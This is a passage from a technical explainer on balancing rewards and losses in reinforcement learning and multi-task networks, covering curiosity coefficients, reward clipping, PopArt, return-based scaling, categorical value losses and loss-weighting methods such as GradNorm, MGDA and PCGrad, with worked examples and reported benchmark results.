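The multiplier α rises when the curious policy earns less score than the score-only policy and falls when it earns more. This works like the submarine's limit on dive times, except that the limit rises as the score-only policy improves instead of being fixed by the designer. While the score-only policy earns nothing, the curious policy easily meets the limit and can explore freely, but it has to match the score-only policy's score once that policy finds a way to earn points. On the map with the corridor, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, steadied once the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

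A run of EIPO had a 65 percent chance of outscoring a run trained on the score alone. On a smaller set of games, Chen and colleagues also tuned a fixed coefficient for each game, and EIPO did better. No single coefficient worked well in every game. One that made the two rewards about equally large helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. A schedule that steadily reduced curiosity did better than a fixed coefficient but worse than EIPO. In some games, such as Carnival, EIPO increased curiosity towards the end.

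EIPO's advantage came mostly from games in which curiosity distracts the agent. In the games where Random Network Distillation beat the score-only agent, EIPO's average normalized score was 436, compared with 427 for the Random Network Distillation bonus with a fixed coefficient and normalized score rewards. The confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

EIPO still requires some choices of scale. It divides the score rewards by a running standard deviation and gives the normalized bonus a coefficient of 1. Since α can't go below 0 in the method's equations, these scales set the maximum weight curiosity can have. Chen and colleagues started α at 0.5 and used a step size of 0.005 in all 61 games. The gains were less consistent with a different kind of bonus, possibly because these settings suited only the original one.

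### Exploration bonuses in 2025 and 2026

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods multiply the curiosity bonus by a fixed coefficient and that performance is very sensitive to its value. Their agent uses a small extra network to learn a separate weight for each state. The network raises the weight in states where a large bonus tends to precede a high score and lowers it elsewhere. They report faster and more stable learning than with fixed weights on small grid-world tasks. However, the designer still sets by hand a global coefficient that multiplies all the learned weights. Until the agent scores, the bonus has nothing to correlate with, so the weights stay near a preset value.

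Ziki (2025), in *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trains a network across many agents' lifetimes to output the curiosity coefficient. The network receives the agent's actions and both normalized rewards, and is trained to maximize the total score an agent collects while learning. After the network was trained on two grid-world tasks, agents using it beat agents with fixed coefficients on new tasks, but all the tasks came from the same family of small grids.

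A simpler option is to shrink the bonus's coefficient on a schedule. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a persistent bonus changes the task and may leave the agent with a policy that does not maximize the score.

Changing the coefficient on an exploration bonus can't correct a bonus that measures the wrong thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes an environment in which the agent can either inspect an alarm or keep a random display running. The display teaches the agent nothing about the world, but it keeps producing varied observations, so a count-based bonus rewards it more than the alarm over a long enough horizon. Bonuses for surprise have the same flaw.

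Researchers now also use exploration bonuses when they train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, because the models' answers can become too similar during training. The main reward is usually for a correct answer, and designers mostly limit the bonus relative to that reward. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for text to which the model assigns low probability. An unlimited bonus would reward strange, low-quality answers, so the method caps it at a fraction of the original reward, which the designer chooses. If that fraction were 0.5, a correct answer worth 1 could earn at most 0.5 extra. The weight of the bonus also falls during training.

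*Count Counts* (2025) describes a count-based bonus for language models and shows how adding it up step by step can make it too large. If each of H steps carries an uncertainty with variance 1, the uncertainty of the total is √H, but adding a bonus of 1 per step gives H. For a chain of 100 steps, the result is 100 instead of 10, and the error grows with the length of the answer. The method filters and standardizes the bonus, then multiplies it by a coefficient so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward to a reward for consistent reasoning without such a coefficient, so the formulas for the two rewards determine their relative weight. A penalty keeps a few very improbable words from dominating the curiosity reward.

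An agent can also use curiosity without turning it into a reward. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent that looks up information when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app and saves what it finds for later. Its designers don't have to weigh curiosity against task success, but they must decide how uncertain the agent has to be before it searches.

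## Reward clipping and PopArt across 57 Atari games

Burda and colleagues clipped each game reward before weighing it against curiosity, counting any reward above 1 as 1 and any below −1 as −1. Reward clipping comes from DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 program that learned to play many Atari games with a single set of training settings. The games score on very different scales. Van Hasselt and colleagues compare Pong, where no reward is larger than 1, with Ms. Pac-Man, where eating one ghost can earn 1,600 points. Clipping let DQN use the same learning rate, the number that sets how far each error moves the network's parameters, for all the games.

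### What clipping does to the goal

Clipping shrinks only the large rewards, so unlike a change of units, it can change the best way to play. Van Hasselt and colleagues value a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man at 25 points, which makes a 1,600-point ghost worth 64 pellets. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the agent maximizes how often it scores and would choose two pellets over one ghost.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes a simplified bowling game with a single throw. With clipped rewards, knocking down one pin earns as much as knocking down all ten, so every throw that knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

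Agents trained with clipped rewards still do well on Atari overall. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues explain that collecting many rewards of any size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. They name Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

Clipping also doesn't put all games on the same scale, because returns still grow when rewards come more often, as Hessel and colleagues point out. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns a clipped reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, while an agent that earns 1 every thousand steps never has a return much above 1.

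### Why large returns cause oversized updates

Doubling the returns doubles both the errors and the last layer's weights, which quadruples the corrections to a network's lower layers. Returns a thousand times as large therefore lead to corrections a million times as large.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the effect by training Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, separately on 57 Atari games. For each game they recorded the typical size of the gradient, the list of corrections to all the parameters. With the original rewards, the typical sizes for 95 percent of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single learning rate was far too small for some games and far too large for others. Clipping the rewards reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude. Their own method, PopArt, used the original rewards and reduced the span to less than two orders of magnitude, with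 typical sizes from roughly 1 to 20.

### How PopArt rescales the targets

The name PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network learns targets on a standard scale, and the agent converts the network's outputs back into game points. When a new target Y arrives, PopArt first updates a running average μ of the targets and a running average ν of their squares, which together give the standard deviation σ:

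μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)

A prime marks the new value, and β sets how fast the averages change. The network then trains on the normalized target (Y − μ′)/σ′. When the lower layers output h for a state, the network's normalized prediction is n = wh + b, and the value estimate in game points is σn + μ.

Changing μ and σ alone would shift the value estimates for every state, including those that were already accurate. PopArt therefore also changes the last layer:

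w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Substituting the two formulas into the new estimate, σ′(w′h + b′) + μ′, gives the old estimate, σwh + σb + μ, so the change of scale does not affect any prediction.

Suppose that μ is 10, σ is 2 (so ν is 104), w is 0.5 and b is 0.2. In a state where h is 2, the normalized prediction is 1.2 and the value estimate is 2 × 1.2 + 10 = 12.4. Now the agent sees a target of 100 in some other state, and β is 0.1:

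| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 10 | 19 |
| Standard deviation σ | 2 | 27.07 |
| Weight w | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| Constant b | 0.2 | −0.318 |
| Value estimate where h = 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| The target of 100 on the normalized scale | 45 | 2.99 |

Without the change to the last layer, the estimate of 12.4 would have jumped to 1.2 × 27.07 + 19 = 51.5. If the averages had been updated after training instead of before, the network would have trained on a target of 45. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalized target is never further from zero than √((1 − β)/β), which is 3 in this example and about 100 when β is 0.0001.

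The PopArt paper also proves that, with plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to leaving the targets unnormalized and dividing the corrections to the lower layers by σ², which exactly cancels the effect of scale. In the earlier example with the bunny's shared parameter, multiplying the wolf rewards by 10 raised the wolf head's pull from 0.5 to 50, and dividing by 10² brings it back to 0.5.

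A small experiment tested the two parts of the method separately. A network learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. The numbers were between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalization, the network needed a very low learning rate to handle the outliers, so it hardly improved between them. With normalization but no change to the last layer, it learned faster, but each outlier disrupted its predictions for the small numbers. With both parts, it did much better than in the other two cases.

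### Original rewards in place of clipped ones

Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared Double DQN with clipped rewards against Double DQN with PopArt and the original rewards. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human 100, PopArt improved the score by a median of 0.4 points and a mean of 34. It did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The average hides large changes in both directions:

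| Game | Clipped rewards | Original rewards with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards in the next dozen or so seconds. An agent with a longer horizon might have avoided the mothership, so the lower score doesn't show that the original rewards were a worse goal. In Star Gunner, however, the PopArt agent scored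 less than a random player (664), which is hard to explain as a different strategy.

### One agent for all 57 games

Hessel and colleagues trained one network on all 57 games at once. They started from IMPALA, an actor-critic agent in which many copies play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. One part of the network, the policy, chooses the actions, and another part estimates values. The learner uses the value estimates only to compute advantages. An advantage is the return the agent got minus the return it expected, and it determines the size and direction of the change to the policy.

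The multi-task version of PopArt has a value head for each game i, with its own mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The policy is the same for all games and receives no label for the game it is playing. It changes in proportion to

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ = (G − vᵢ)/σᵢ

where G is the return, nᵢ is the normalized prediction and vᵢ = σᵢnᵢ + μᵢ is the value estimate in game points. The right-hand side is the advantage divided by the game's standard deviation. An advantage of 200 points in a game with a standard deviation of 1,000 therefore changes the policy as much as an advantage of 2 points in a game with a standard deviation of 10.

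One pair of statistics would not have been enough for all the games. During training, the mean return exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never passed 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the mean return grew by several orders of magnitude as the agent improved.

The researchers also tested the method on DmLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, including navigation, memory and laser tag. The table gives scores as a percentage of human performance. The Atari scores are medians over the games, and the DeepMind Lab scores are means over the tasks, with each task's score capped at 100.

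| Test | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards, random starts | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| Atari, clipped rewards, human starts | 28.5 | 101.5 |
| Atari, original rewards, random starts | 0.3 | 107.0 |
| Atari, original rewards, human starts | 1.0 | 93.7 |
| DeepMind Lab, training tasks | 60.6 | 73.5 |
| DeepMind Lab, test tasks | 58.4 | 72.8 |

With the original rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half the games. PopArt also nearly doubled the median score with clipped rewards, which is consistent with clipping leaving differences in how often games give rewards. A control agent with a separate value head for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so PopArt's gain did not come from the extra heads.

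Hessel and colleagues note that the agent was trained on 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents trained on 200 million each. This counts only one of the 24 agents they trained in parallel to tune the learning rate and other settings.

The improvement on DeepMind Lab was smaller but consistent, since the agents with PopArt beat the others in all three repetitions. To encourage exploration on these tasks, the researchers squashed each reward into the range from −1 to 1, then multiplied positive rewards by 5 and negative rewards by 0.3. A positive reward therefore outweighs a negative reward of the same size about 17 times. PopArt preserves this ratio because both rewards belong to the same task, so it divides both by the same σ.

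### Equal influence on learning, unequal influence on actions

Each action affects only one of the 57 games, so dividing a game's advantages by its σ changes only how much of the shared network's capacity goes to that game. A bunny with a food module and a wolf module has to choose one action for both, so its choice can depend on whether it adds the modules' value estimates v or their normalized predictions n.

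Suppose the bunny adds the unnormalized estimates v. At the fork, the food module's action gap is 1 in favor of left and the wolf module's is 0.5 in favor of right, so the bunny goes left. Multiplying the wolf rewards by 10 also multiplies the wolf module's σ by 10. PopArt uses σ to convert the predictions back to the original scale, so the wolf module's gap becomes 5 and the bunny goes right. PopArt keeps the wolf rewards from distorting the food estimates, but the raw rewards still determine the bunny's priorities.

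Accuracy can still be a problem, because PopArt evens out the errors only on the normalized scale. If both heads have a typical error of 0.05 on that scale, a module with a σ of 100 has an error of 5 in its original units. This could outweigh the other module's action gap of 1 even when the first module's true values do not differ between actions.

Now suppose the bunny adds the normalized predictions n. The means don't affect the choice, so this is a weighted sum in which each module's weight is 1/σ. The factor of 10 cancels, but so does any larger reward the designer gave the wolf module on purpose. This was Humphrys's objection to z-scores.

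The weight 1/σ also depends on more than the current decision, because PopArt's σ measures how much a module's returns vary across all of the agent's recent experience. Variance voting instead measures how much the module's values differ between actions. Suppose the wolf module has a σ of 0.5, so its action gap of 0.5 at the fork becomes 1. Early in training, the food module also has a σ of 0.5, so its gap of 1 becomes 2 and the bunny goes left. Later the bunny gets better at finding food in some parts of the grid, and the food module's σ rises to 4. Its gap at the fork is now 0.25, so the bunny goes right, although the values of both paths haven't changed.

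The same applies to a single policy that learns from several rewards in one game. Dividing each reward's advantage by its own σ before summing the advantages changes the policy's objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that normalization can separate the natural size of a quantity from its importance. This is useful only if the designer specifies the importance, for instance by choosing a weight for each normalized term. The weights keep a fixed meaning only if σ stops changing.

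### Where PopArt did worse

Pohlen and colleagues tried PopArt in an agent that learns partly from recordings of an expert human player, which make up a quarter of every training batch. The agent learned some games with PopArt but did significantly worse overall than with their own method. They suggest that the expert's play contains very large rewards from the first batch on, and that early updates may have damaged the network before the running statistics adjusted. Van Hasselt and colleagues' guarantee still allows normalized targets of up to 100 when β is 0.0001, so this explanation is plausible. Pohlen and colleagues did not test it, and they ran the comparison for only 40 hours.

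Schaul and colleagues found a different failure in Asterix. The game's score resets to zero at one million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt computes its statistics from recent data, so its scale jumped at each reset and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed.

### Squashing the values

Pohlen and colleagues' own method leaves the rewards alone and compresses the values. The network learns h(Q) instead of Q, where

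h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

This is roughly a square root for most values, and it turns 100 into 10.05 and 10,000 into about 199. To compute a target, the agent converts the next state's value back to the original scale, adds the reward and compresses the result again. With this method, expert recordings and a discount factor of 0.999, the agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. When the researchers removed the compression, training remained stable but the agent scored significantly worse on six test games.

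Since h always rises with z, compression preserves the order of actions whose outcomes are certain. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same in a deterministic environment, but it may change when outcomes are random. Suppose one action earns 100 for certain and another earns 250 or nothing, with equal chances. The second earns 125 on average, so the agent should choose it. But the network learns the average of the compressed outcomes, which is (17.34 + 0)/2 = 8.67 for the second action, less than the 10.05 for the first, so the agent chooses the certain reward.

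Compression causes another problem if an agent adds compressed values from several modules. A module that values two actions at 0 and 1 has a compressed gap of 0.42, while a module that values them at 100 and 104 has a compressed gap of 0.24, so the module with the larger preference has less influence because its values are further from zero. The agent has to convert the values back before adding them, as with van Seijen and colleagues' logarithms.

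### Scaling the errors

Schaul and colleagues prefer to rescale the errors and leave the rewards, targets and values in their original units because the values may later be combined, a concern that matters for an agent with several modules. They note that the original scale may be unnecessary if all that matters is which action has the highest value in one head.

Their method, return-based scaling, divides every error by a σ that it computes from three statistics:

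σ² = Var[R] + Var[γ] × E[G²]

R is the reward, G is the return and E[G²] is the average squared return. The discount factor γ has a variance because it is 0 on the last step of an episode, when no future rewards remain. The formula approximates how much the errors vary early in training.

Two invented games of 100 steps show what the second term adds. With no discounting before the end, Var[γ] is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in both. The first game gives a reward of 1 on the last step only. Its reward variance is also 0.0099 and its return is 1 at every step, so σ is √0.0198 ≈ 0.14, and the method multiplies the errors by about seven. The second game gives a reward of 1 on every step. Its rewards never vary, so they can't be divided by their standard deviation, which is zero. Its average squared return is about 3,384, so σ is about 5.8, and the method divides the errors by about six.

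The statistics cover all the data the agent has ever seen, so they need no β, and one outlier reward in Asterix barely changes them. A reward much larger than any earlier one must still be included in the statistics before the agent learns from it, so the method also computes σ for the current batch and uses the larger of the two values.

On 57 Atari games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with one value head. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that already adapts the size of each parameter's update. They also tested an agent with ten heads, one for each combination of five discount factors (from 0 to 1) and two kinds of reward, clipped and original. A bandit algorithm picked the head that controlled each episode, much as in Agent57. Without scaling, typical losses differed about a hundredfold between discount factors and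 even more between clipped and original rewards, and the agent did no better than one with a single head. With scaling, it did far better and every head's estimates became more accurate.

Much of the gain seems to come from letting the bandit choose a head with clipped rewards wherever clipping helps the true score. The evidence is also limited to one run per game. PopArt did almost as well in the ten-head agent by most measures but had a much lower median. Schaul and colleagues expect their method to combine well with techniques, common in supervised learning, that balance the gradients of several tasks.

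In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues also described a version of PopArt that uses percentiles to limit the effect of outliers. DreamerV3, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides its returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It never divides by less than 1, so it doesn't magnify the noise in tasks where returns are tiny. This scaling is mainly meant to give a fixed bonus for varied behavior a similar weight relative to the reward in every task.

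### Predicting values as categories

The methods so far mostly keep the squared error and change its inputs. Recent multi-task agents often change the loss instead. The network then outputs, rather than a single number, a probability for each point on a fixed grid of possible values, and the value estimate is the probability-weighted average of the grid points.

If the grid runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, a target of 3.4 becomes a probability of 0.6 on 3 and 0.4 on 4. The network trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories. The correction to the score for each grid point is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1. With squared error and a prediction of 0, the correction is a thousand times larger for a target of 3,400 than for a target of 3.4. But a target of 3,400 doesn't fit on this grid. Cutting it down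 to 10 is clipping again, and stretching the grid makes small values hard to tell apart.

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, also normalize rewards. They divide each task's rewards by the highest return the agent has achieved in that task so far, so that all tasks fit on one grid. They describe large rewards under a squared error as implicitly prioritizing tasks. When they used raw rewards and a squared error on nine tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, errors and gradients varied widely between tasks. Normalizing the rewards helped in part, and adding the categorical loss helped further.

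Tests of the full method covered 283 tasks from five sets of simulations, with the same settings for every task. One network trained on many tasks matched or beat strong agents trained on each task alone. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it reached the performance of the best single-task agents with 40 times fewer updates.

Reward scale explained only part of the improvement. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the method's three main components on the nine humanoid tasks. A larger, regularized value network accounted for about 60 percent of the improvement. The categorical loss and task embeddings, which are short lists of learned numbers that identify the current task, accounted for the rest. Larger networks also had fewer conflicts between tasks, where two tasks push the same parameters in opposite directions. The network has one value output for all tasks, unlike Hessel and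 colleagues' agent, and this worked better than a separate output for each task.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes a humanoid-control agent that learns many tasks, using a categorical loss to predict both rewards and values, with no reward normalization. This is simpler, but a categorical loss only limits each task's influence and does not make all tasks equal. On a grid from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 10, a rise in one task's return from 400 to 500 moves all the probability to a different grid point. A rise from 4 to 5 in another task moves only a tenth of it, though both are 25% improvements. Whether this slows learning depends on how widely the tasks' rewards differ.

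In all of these multi-task tests, the agent performs one task at a time. A designer using such a network for competing drives has to check the units of its outputs. Under Nauman and colleagues' normalization, a value of 0.5 means half of the best return so far for that task. If the best return is 20 for food and 2 for avoiding the wolf, adding the raw outputs would count each unit of wolf reward as much as ten units of food reward. The ratio would change whenever the bunny beat its best return on either task.

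## Balancing losses and gradients among vision tasks in one network

PopArt kept high-scoring Atari games from dominating a shared network, and computer vision has a similar problem. A household robot might use one network to predict, for every pixel of a camera image, how far away the surface is, what kind of object it belongs to and which way it faces. One network takes less computation to run than three, and what it learns for one task can help with the others. The tasks share most of the layers, and each has its own output.

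Each task also has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Training usually lowers a weighted sum of the losses:

total loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

The tasks compete only for the shared layers, not for an action, because the robot can report depth and labels at the same time.

### Metres and millimetres

Suppose the depth loss is the average absolute error, and the network is off by 0.2 metres on average. In metres the loss is 0.2, and in millimetres it is 200. The gradient also becomes 1,000 times as large. (With a squared error, both would grow by a factor of a million.)

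With depth measured in metres, one shared parameter might receive a correction of +0.2 from the depth loss, −1 from the label loss and +0.3 from the surface-direction loss. The total is −0.5, so the parameter goes down. With depth in millimetres, the depth correction becomes +200 and the total is 200 − 1 + 0.3 = 199.3, so the parameter goes up and the other two tasks have almost no influence on it.

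The Adam training algorithm only partly solves the problem. For each parameter, it divides the average recent correction by the typical size of recent corrections, so multiplying all three losses by 1,000 leaves the step unchanged. If only the depth loss grows, Adam shrinks the 199.3 to a step of ordinary size, but the step still goes up instead of down. Adam cancels the effect of the depth unit in the depth task's own output layer, which receives corrections from depth alone, but the ratios between the weighted losses still matter in the shared layers.

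### Learning the weights from the noise

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, observed that the best weights depend on whether the measurements are in metres, centimetres or millimetres, and on how noisy each task is. They let the network learn the weights. For a task with a squared error, they assume that the true answer differs from the prediction by random noise with standard deviation σ. Maximizing the likelihood of the data then means minimizing

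L/(2σ²) + log σ

The first term favors a large σ, which shrinks the task's loss, and the second term penalizes a large σ. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L

The task's gradient is ∇L/(2σ²), which becomes ∇L/(2L) at this value of σ. A change of unit that multiplies L by some factor also multiplies ∇L by that factor, so the factor cancels. For example, a squared depth error of 0.04 m² gets a weight of 12.5. In millimetres, the same error is 40,000 mm² and gets a weight of 0.0000125, so the weighted error is 0.5 in both cases. Classification tasks need an approximation, but it leads to the same ∇L/(2L).

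In practice the network adjusts σ gradually, so σ² follows L with a delay. Kendall and colleagues found that σ settled within a few hundred training steps, whatever its starting value.

They tested the method on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, with three tasks: labeling each pixel, identifying which individual object it belongs to, and estimating inverse depth. The first score in the table is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. The other two are errors, so lower is better.

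| Training | Label overlap | Object error | Inverse depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network per task | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Best fixed weights from a search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Learned weights | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

Equal weights lowered the label task's score by more than nine percentage points, though they improved the other two tasks. The best fixed weights, 0.89 for labels, 0.01 for objects and 0.1 for depth, achieved most of the learned weights' gains. Kendall and colleagues think the gap remained because their search was coarse and because learned weights can change during training.

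Removing the units from the losses still leaves a trade-off between the tasks. Substituting σ² = L into the formula gives ½ + ½ log L, so the network in effect minimizes the sum of the logarithms of its losses. Halving the depth loss then lowers the total exactly as much as halving the label loss. This may or may not suit a robot that needs accurate depth to avoid falling down stairs. Kendall and colleagues ask whether learning several tasks is an ill-posed problem without a single higher-level goal.

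### GradNorm and equal learning speed

The weight 1/(2L) also grows as a task improves. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, found that it can grow too large too quickly, so that training starts fast and then deteriorates. Their method works on the gradients directly. At each step it measures the length of every task's weighted gradient in the last shared layer, and then adjusts the weights to move each length towards a target:

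target for task i = average length × rᵢ^α

Here rᵢ measures how far behind the task is. It is the task's current loss as a share of its starting loss, divided by the average of these shares over all the tasks. Suppose the depth loss has fallen to 20 percent of its starting value and the label loss to 60 percent. The average is 40 percent, so r is 0.5 for depth and 1.5 for labels. At α = 0 both tasks get gradients of the same length. At α = 1.5, the value Chen and colleagues preferred for indoor scenes, the label gradient should be about 5.2 times as long as the depth gradient. Changing the unit of a loss doesn't change its ratio to its starting value, so r and the relative lengths of the tasks' target gradients stay the same.

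*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey, notes that GradNorm, unlike uncertainty weighting, balances the pace of learning without accounting for how noisy each task is. The two methods can therefore move the weights in opposite directions. On photographs of faces, uncertainty weighting raised the weight on locating landmarks (the eyes, nose and mouth) relative to the classification tasks, while GradNorm cut it to 0.01 or less. At the higher image resolution, the gender classification error was 38.1 percent with uncertainty weighting, 18.6 percent with equal weights and 14.4 percent with GradNorm. GradNorm's small weight on the landmark task did not worsen that task's results.

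Chen and colleagues also trained a network for the household robot's three tasks on NYUv2, a set of indoor images. All three measures are errors:

| Training | Depth | Labels | Surface direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network per task | 1.038 | 70.0 | 0.169 |
| Equal weights | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Fixed weights, averaged from a GradNorm run | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

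The last row comes from a network that Chen and colleagues retrained with GradNorm's average weights held fixed. It did about as well as GradNorm, so most of the gain here came from finding good weights rather than changing them during training. On a larger version of the dataset, fixed weights again did about as well with one network design, but with the other, GradNorm was clearly better on two of the three tasks.

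In another test, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with random fixed loss weights, and none did as well as GradNorm. Networks tended to do worse the further their loss weights were from the average weights GradNorm chose. They stopped these runs at 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps, so the comparison shows that GradNorm finds good weights quickly, but does not show that fixed weights would do worse in a full run. GradNorm added about 5 percent to training time.

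GradNorm has trouble with tasks that cannot improve. In the face experiments, the classifiers for glasses and pose always settled on the most common answer. Their losses stopped falling, so GradNorm kept raising their weights.

### The shortest combined gradient

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, look for a step that improves every task. Their method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), builds on a 2012 result by Jean-Antoine Désidéri. It searches for nonnegative task weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If that gradient is not zero, a small descent step along it lowers every loss. If it is zero, no small step can improve one task without making another worse, and the shared layers stop changing.

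Suppose a network has two shared parameters, and the correction is (1, 0) for the label task and (0, 10) for the depth task. The shortest weighted average of the two corrections gives labels a weight of about 0.99 and depth a weight of about 0.01, so the step is (0.99, 0.099). This step lowers both losses at the same rate, 0.99 per unit of step size.

Two losses can fall at the same rate in their own units while the tasks make different amounts of progress. If depth is in millimetres, its correction becomes (0, 10,000) and its weight drops to about one hundred-millionth. Both losses still fall at the same rate, but depth's rate is now in millimetres, so it represents a much smaller improvement. The task with the largest numbers dominates an unweighted sum, while MGDA without rescaling gives it almost no weight. Sener and Koltun's code therefore rescales each gradient before combining them,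 and the result depends on the rescaling method.

Computing a separate gradient for each task makes training time grow with the number of tasks. Sener and Koltun save time by using gradients with respect to the shared layers' output instead of the layers' parameters. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, this reduced training from 430 hours to 16 and slightly lowered the error.

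The average error on CelebA was 9.62 percent with equal weights, 9.53 with uncertainty weighting, 8.44 with GradNorm and 8.25 with MGDA. Sener and Koltun did not search for good fixed weights on CelebA because searching over 40 weights was not feasible. On Cityscapes, the label overlap was 54.6 percent with equal weights, 64.8 with GradNorm and 66.6 with MGDA.

### Conflict in direction

Two tasks' gradients can differ in length, direction or both. GradNorm and uncertainty weighting change only the lengths. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) say that two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. They argue that a conflict does little harm by itself, because the summed gradient still gives the right direction for reducing the total loss. It does harm when one gradient is also much longer and the loss curves steeply,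 because a step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than expected from the gradients.

Their method, PCGrad, changes gradients only when they conflict. It then removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

gᵢ becomes gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

Suppose the label correction is (1, 0) and the depth correction is (−1, 1). PCGrad changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), then updates the network with their sum, (0.5, 1.5). The original sum, (0, 1), would have left the label loss unchanged, while the new step improves both tasks.

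If the depth correction is ten times as long, the original sum is (−9, 10), which makes the labels worse. PCGrad's step is (0.5, 10.5), which still improves them. But almost all of that step comes from the depth correction, so PCGrad prevents the harm to the labels without balancing the two tasks' influence. When the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad leaves them unchanged, however unequal their lengths.

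On NYUv2, adding PCGrad to a strong existing network improved eight of nine measures, including label overlap, which rose from 17.7 to 20.2 percent. Yu and colleagues also tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button. One agent trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70 percent of the 50 tasks in the larger one, while a shared agent trained without it learned fewer than half. Separate agents eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

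The researchers tested one version of PCGrad that changed only the gradients' lengths and another that changed only their directions. Both did worse than the full method. The length-only version did much worse, performing about as well as GradNorm.

### The case for fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 found that the simple baselines in these comparisons had been too weak. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared the simplest option, a sum of the task losses with every weight set to 1, with MGDA, PCGrad and three other specialized methods. They ran all the methods in one code base and tuned standard regularization for each.

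None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum on two overlaid handwritten digits, CelebA or Cityscapes. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. In Meta-World, the plain sum did about as well as the other methods. PCGrad's average on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum.

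Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly because they happen to reduce overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the total loss could still fall, and PCGrad also adds randomness. Stopping early and adding noise are both known to help a network perform well on new data. Results on CelebA fit this explanation. Without other protections against overfitting, the special methods delayed it much as an ordinary penalty on large parameters did for the plain sum. GradNorm's results also fit, since on the larger indoor dataset it lowered the depth error on new images by about 5 percent while leaving a much higher loss on the training images.

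Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained 54 small networks to translate from English into French and Chinese, combining nine weightings with six learning rates. The special methods produced only trade-offs that some fixed weighting also reached. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training.

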